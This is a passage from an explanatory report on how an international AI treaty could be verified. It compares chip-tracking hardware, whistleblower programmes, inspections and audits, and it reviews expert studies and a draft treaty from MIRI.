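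China had no easy way to verify the denial. Customers can read the code of an open-source monitoring program, but that code does not reveal everything in the chip's firmware or circuits. Nvidia could not prove that the chip had no hidden function just by publishing more about the visible ones. The regulator also acted before any American law required tracking, so a proposal was enough to raise the suspicion.

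A treaty that relied on features built into chips would face this problem on both sides, since each state might have to trust chips that the other's industry made. The United States is also promoting location checks to deny chips to China, so Chinese officials may find it hard to accept similar technology later as a neutral way for both countries to show compliance. Jointly designed devices might be easier to accept. Human inspectors might also spy, but they can't switch off a data centre from abroad.

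### Staff, auditors and resident evaluators

Rules for AI companies rely even more on people and on what the companies report. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and an American executive order set reporting thresholds until the government revoked it in January 2025. Britain tests models by voluntary agreement with developers. As Ansari points out, none of the three set up an independent technical way to check the amount of computing a developer reports.

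California has protected some whistleblowers at leading AI developers since January 2026. Its law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the largest of them must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. It doesn't cover many of the people who might know about a secret training run, such as builders, guards and purchasing clerks. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026 and extend to contractors and suppliers' staff.

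Congress has considered two more measures. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 bill, would protect people who report dangers or violations at AI companies. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports of illegal chip exports. BIS fined the software company Cadence $95 million for illegal exports in 2025, and a person whose report led to that fine would have received $9.5 million to $28.5 million under the bill. The bill would also require credible reports to lead to an investigation within 60 days. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House.

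Audits are at an earlier stage. Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that promises internal controls and an external auditor. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Like the resident team that B might send to watch A's large training runs, evaluators who work inside a company could notice things that an annual auditor would miss. But these are promises, and either company could limit the evaluators' access or end the arrangement. It is unclear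 whether any evaluators had started work under the pledges by early December.

| Measure | Relies mainly on | Legally binding? | Begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US end-use checks | People | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia's location software | Software and chips | No, a company requirement | Yes, but with no timetable for the new requirement |
| Chip Security Act | Either | If it passes | No |
| California whistleblower law | People | Yes | Yes, January 2026 |
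| EU whistleblower rules | People | Yes | Yes, August 2026 |
| US federal whistleblower bills | People | If they pass | No |
| Illinois audits | People | Yes | No, from 2028 |
| White House accord | People | No | Signed September 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | People | No | Pledged September 2026 |

### Whether people are better or just available

The measures that governments and companies have adopted rely mostly on people, and the main reason seems to be that people are available. BIS already had officers at embassies, and legislators could extend existing whistleblower protections without waiting for new technology. Avellar and Grunewald considered only methods that could be ready in about a year, so their list was likely to favour people. The checks in the audit were also too patchy to suggest that BIS chose them because they worked well.

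Nvidia's behaviour supports this explanation. Once its location software was usable and Congress was pressing it about smuggling, the company made the software compulsory for many foreign customers within months of general release. It also kept its physical inspections, which suggests that the software does not replace them. A smuggler can leave the program off a stolen chip, and someone then has to look for the chip in person.

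People are also better suited to checking many of the rules for AI companies because those rules have a different purpose from a treaty. A regulator may want to know whether managers ignored a warning or a safety test was adequate. It can learn this from employees and auditors, but not from a power meter. State B would have similar questions about A's safety tests, but it would also need to know whether A had trained a model in secret.

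Domestic authorities have powers that B would lack. They can search offices, demand documents and prosecute people who lie. BIS reports 162 indictments in 2025. Whistleblower laws likewise protect an employee who reports a company to its own government. If A's government had ordered the violation, A's regulator would be the wrong place to report it. An auditor licensed by A would be in much the same position.

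End-use checks abroad are closer to treaty inspections because American officers need the cooperation of foreign buyers and governments. When a buyer refuses a check, the United States can restrict its future purchases, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed. That threat is strong against a company that depends on American chips, but it would be much weaker against a state that already has a million chips and can make more.

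## How expert studies rank and combine the methods

No AI treaty exists yet, so nobody can compare hardware and people by how many violations each has caught. The published comparisons draw on earlier research, precedents from other fields and conversations with experts. They agree fairly well on which methods states could use soon, but much less on which would catch a state determined to cheat.

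### What the studies rated

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation each needs. Five need no consent from the suspected state: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need permission to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two, location tracking and automatic reports from chips, need rules on how manufacturers design the hardware.

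Whistleblowing is in the first group because State B can offer rewards and protection without State A's consent. Wasil and colleagues add that a determined state might stop its employees from contacting B. They suggest regular face-to-face meetings as a remedy, but these would need A's consent.

Later in 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated a much larger set of 114 entries in four tables. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means a method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means it is politically unrealistic or technically very difficult. They also estimated how long each method would take to design and deploy, assuming governments were as committed as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

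Baker and colleagues assessed over 20 mechanisms on effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed of setup and cost. They grouped the better ones into their six layers and asked 18 experts to look for mistakes or answer technical questions. Ansari rated only the readiness of hardware, on a four-point scale from working prototypes to concepts that nobody yet knows how to build. Where earlier sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious rating.

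| Study | What it compared | Main criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | 10 methods | Access needed, precedents, ways to evade | No method is foolproof, so states should combine them |
| Scher and Thiergart | 114 entries | Technical feasibility and lead time | Whistleblowing and interviews: high, under 1 year. flexHEGs: medium, 2–5 years |
| Baker and colleagues | Over 20 mechanisms in 6 layers | Six criteria, including effectiveness and cost | People available soonest, hardware potentially more precise |
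| Ansari | 20 hardware mechanisms | Technical readiness | Those most needed for treaties are least mature |

A high feasibility rating does not mean that a method is effective. Scher and Thiergart also give one to developers' own reports of their safety tests, but note that such reports provide very little confidence by themselves. They do expect whistleblowing and interviews to be effective, because both have strong precedents. They describe most of their feasibility ratings as quick estimates in which they have low confidence.

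The studies are also not fully independent of each other. Scher and Thiergart cite the RAND work, then unpublished, as their source on whistleblower programmes and a paper by Wasil and others as their source on interviews. They also thank Baker and Harack for discussions or feedback. Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with the idea of regular meetings with employees. Several favourable ratings of whistleblowing therefore come from one small group of researchers who read each other's drafts.

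### Why RAND and Oxford disagree about people

The clearest disagreement is between the two large studies of 2025. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblowing, interviews or national intelligence could each verify a whole agreement alone if states fully implemented that method. Harack and colleagues, at Oxford, argue against making an agreement depend on people, because doing so would put secrets at risk and because the Prover has power over its own staff.

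Part of the difference comes from RAND's requirement that a layer cover all four of the Verifier's questions. A whistleblower programme easily meets that test because employees could report any type of violation. But the test sets no minimum for how often a method would reveal the violations it could reveal, and Baker and colleagues leave that open for all three personnel-based layers.

How well each method works also depends on the rule that a treaty sets. RAND's analysis covers jobs that keep thousands of chips busy for months, and a project of that size usually needs many people. For smaller uses of an advanced model, Baker and colleagues doubt that the personnel-based layers would work, because only a few people would have to know. They think on-chip features and network taps might still work. The Oxford report considers secret work by armed forces and intelligence agencies, which can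 choose a small and loyal staff. A large project is much more likely to leak than a small one, so each study could be right about the cases it considers.

The studies' assumptions about the opponent explain less of the difference between them. Both studies require methods that work against a state determined to hide a violation, but they differ over what such a state would agree to. RAND's whistleblower layer is fully implemented when A sends the right employees to B's guarded building and cannot find out who talked. Harack and colleagues doubt that a state would ever accept interviews thorough enough to be reliable. If they are right, RAND's claim may be true but rarely useful, because few states would fully implement the layer.

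The remaining disagreement is about how people behave inside a large secret project, and the published leak rates are too uncertain to settle it. A treaty that would fail if a single violation went undetected should therefore not depend on employees to report violations. But B loses little by giving them a safe way to report, and RAND's argument is a good reason to set up such programmes early.

### Rules that chip monitoring cannot verify

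All these comparisons mainly concern rules on large amounts of computing. A treaty might also ban some AI research, since better algorithms would otherwise let a state train the same model with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures for such a ban. Five, such as public statements by leaders, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher groups the measures by target and ranks those in each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks.

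For covert projects, whistleblowers rank first and intelligence gathering second. Chip monitoring does badly because research ideas have no physical form and many experiments are small. Scher cites Barnett's estimate that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-class chips to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP. In the running example, eight chips could do that much computing in less than four days.

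Random sampling cannot find an experiment of 10^21 FLOP. Such an experiment is 100,000 times smaller than a run at the treaty limit, so B would need about 38 million snapshots a year instead of 380, which would take 38,000 inspectors. Even then, B would still have to work out whether the treaty banned the experiment, and would have missed every chip outside the monitoring system.

The number of people to talk to is much smaller. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter for the most advanced AI. If 50,000 of them each visited a Verifier's building twice a year for half an hour, the Verifier would need about 30 full-time interviewers. Some researchers would lie and others would stay away, so the interviews could not guarantee B any particular chance of detection. For this rule, however, the common objection that people do not scale applies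 more strongly to checking chips.

This makes relying on people the best available method against covert research, but it is still not reliable. A team that needs only eight chips may also need only a few members, which makes a leak less likely.

Chip monitoring can still catch a secret research team when it tests or uses its ideas on a large model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the value of some important innovations depends on the scale of training. The team will therefore be tempted to borrow a large cluster, which B probably monitors. Scher suggests that software could review the training code there for unfamiliar methods. A can avoid that review if it also has a large hidden cluster.

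For organisations that have declared themselves, Scher ranks automated review first and full-time human auditors second. Software would screen code, experiment logs and research documents, and pass on only apparent violations. Human auditors have a good precedent in the resident inspectors that the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Software would reveal fewer of the organisation's secrets than auditors would, but inspectors would have to confirm that it had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

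The advantage of human sources may not last. Most AI research now needs both experts and chips, but once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project will need only the chips. Scher expects AI to take over much more of the work within several years. Secret data centres, which Scher already considers the hardest problem, would then become more dangerous, and fewer people could report on the research inside them.

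Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers would be good at revealing whether most of a company's employees follow required security practices, because staff see those practices every day. A network tap would show only part of how well employees follow these practices.

### What a second layer adds

Most of the studies recommend using several methods together. Wasil and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers a hole in another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses.

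If one layer has a 70 per cent chance of detecting a violation and a second has a 50 per cent chance, and they fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. Together they therefore have an 85 per cent chance of detecting it.

A shared weakness reduces this. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that A has found a trick that defeats both layers, perhaps by controlling the building where both operate. To keep the same averages, the layers must detect 87.5 and 62.5 per cent of violations when A has no such trick. The combined chance of detection is then

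0.8 × (1 − 0.125 × 0.375) ≈ 0.76.

In the worst case, the second layer catches only violations that the first already catches, so the chance of detection stays at 70 per cent.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", but some share weaknesses. Network taps and power sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse the Prover's records, so a flaw in that cluster could undermine both layers. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on the loyalty of the same employees. If A expels all foreigners, B loses its inspectors and interviews, and probably its access to the devices. National intelligence is the layer most likely to survive an expulsion.

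Making two layers independent does not help them detect something that neither covers. In the next table's example, B already has a hardware layer that has a 70 per cent chance of catching violations on known chips but cannot find a hidden data centre. B can add either a second device or a network of informants.

| B's system | Violation on known chips | Hidden data centre | Chance of catching a state that picks the easier route |
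|---|---|---|---|
| First device only | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| With a second device (50% on known chips) | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| With informants (20% on both) | 76% | 20% | 20% |

The informants are much less effective on known chips than the second device, but they are the better purchase if A can choose where to cheat. Adding a third and a fourth device would not change that. By the same reasoning, devices would be the better purchase if B had excellent informants but no way to check what ran in the declared data centres.

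More layers also produce more false alarms. Suppose that in a year of full compliance, the first layer has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm and the second a 10 per cent chance. If B acts on either alarm, it has a 14.5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting A. If it acts only when both layers raise an alarm, that chance falls to 0.5 per cent, but B then detects just 35 per cent of real violations. B can avoid this choice by treating a single alarm as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in one place, a temporary pause of the suspect cluster, and finally partial penalties. For example, a power reading could lead to an interview, or an informant's report could lead to a re-run.

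### Starting with access and adding devices

The lead times suggest an order in which states could introduce the methods. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart did their study, describes in-person inspection as possible almost immediately, while secure chips first need better protection against tampering. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), so it has a strong interest in methods that are ready soon. Its order still matches Ansari's, which comes from a separate review of the hardware.

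| Method | Estimated lead time | Estimate used by |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers, chip counts, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Limits on the connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Comparing power and network readings with those of approved jobs | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Guarantee processors added beside existing chips | 2–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
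| Re-running parts of declared work | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Computing meters built into new chips | 1.5–4 years to develop, then 4 to spread | Ansari |

In the first phase, verification relies on access instead of technology. Inspectors count chips, install cameras and, if A allows it, read the code the chips run. A might accept this exposure during a crisis but refuse it in calmer times. Later, devices would let B learn the same facts with less access.

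Inspectors and simple equipment can work together early on to check the limits on connections. Large training runs need fast links among thousands of chips, whereas a model can answer users on a much smaller group. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow ones between them. Inspectors and cameras would check the cables and network equipment, and nobody would need to see A's code. At the speeds in the running example, one such group would need about 62 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The limits might prevent some permitted uses, such as generating video, and could become ineffective if methods of training over slow links improve.

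These lead times depend heavily on political will. Scher and Thiergart published their estimates in November 2024, and two years later states have built none of the systems for use in a treaty. A state signing a treaty now would therefore have to begin with the first phase. The estimates could still be right, because they assume an effort that governments have not made.

### The mix in a draft agreement

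The most detailed combination of methods is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty text by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a hundredth of the limit in the running example, and A's average data centre could do that much computation in about 28 hours.

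The draft uses different methods for different rules. To find existing chips, governments would combine company reports, supply-chain records, power data, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They would bring the chips together in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. For the ban on dangerous research, the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and other human sources.

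Under this plan, people do most of the verification at the start, and devices gradually take over the monitoring of known chips. People remain responsible for verifying the research ban, while the search for hidden chips relies on both people and data such as supply-chain records. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will is missing.

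Their confidence depends on inspectors being able to check chip use before the secure chips exist. The low limit makes that harder, because one isolated group of 128 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days. Either the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would have to check what each group was doing. Random sampling at this limit would take only about 38 inspectors, but they would still need a reliable record of what each chip had run.

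The draft also bans concentrating more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed in the running example, they would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single legal cluster poses little threat to the training limit. Five clusters working together could reach it within a year, which is one reason to restrict research on training across distant sites. One cluster could also complete about 200 experiments of 10^21 FLOP a year without breaking the rule on chips, so B would have to learn about them from the people involved.
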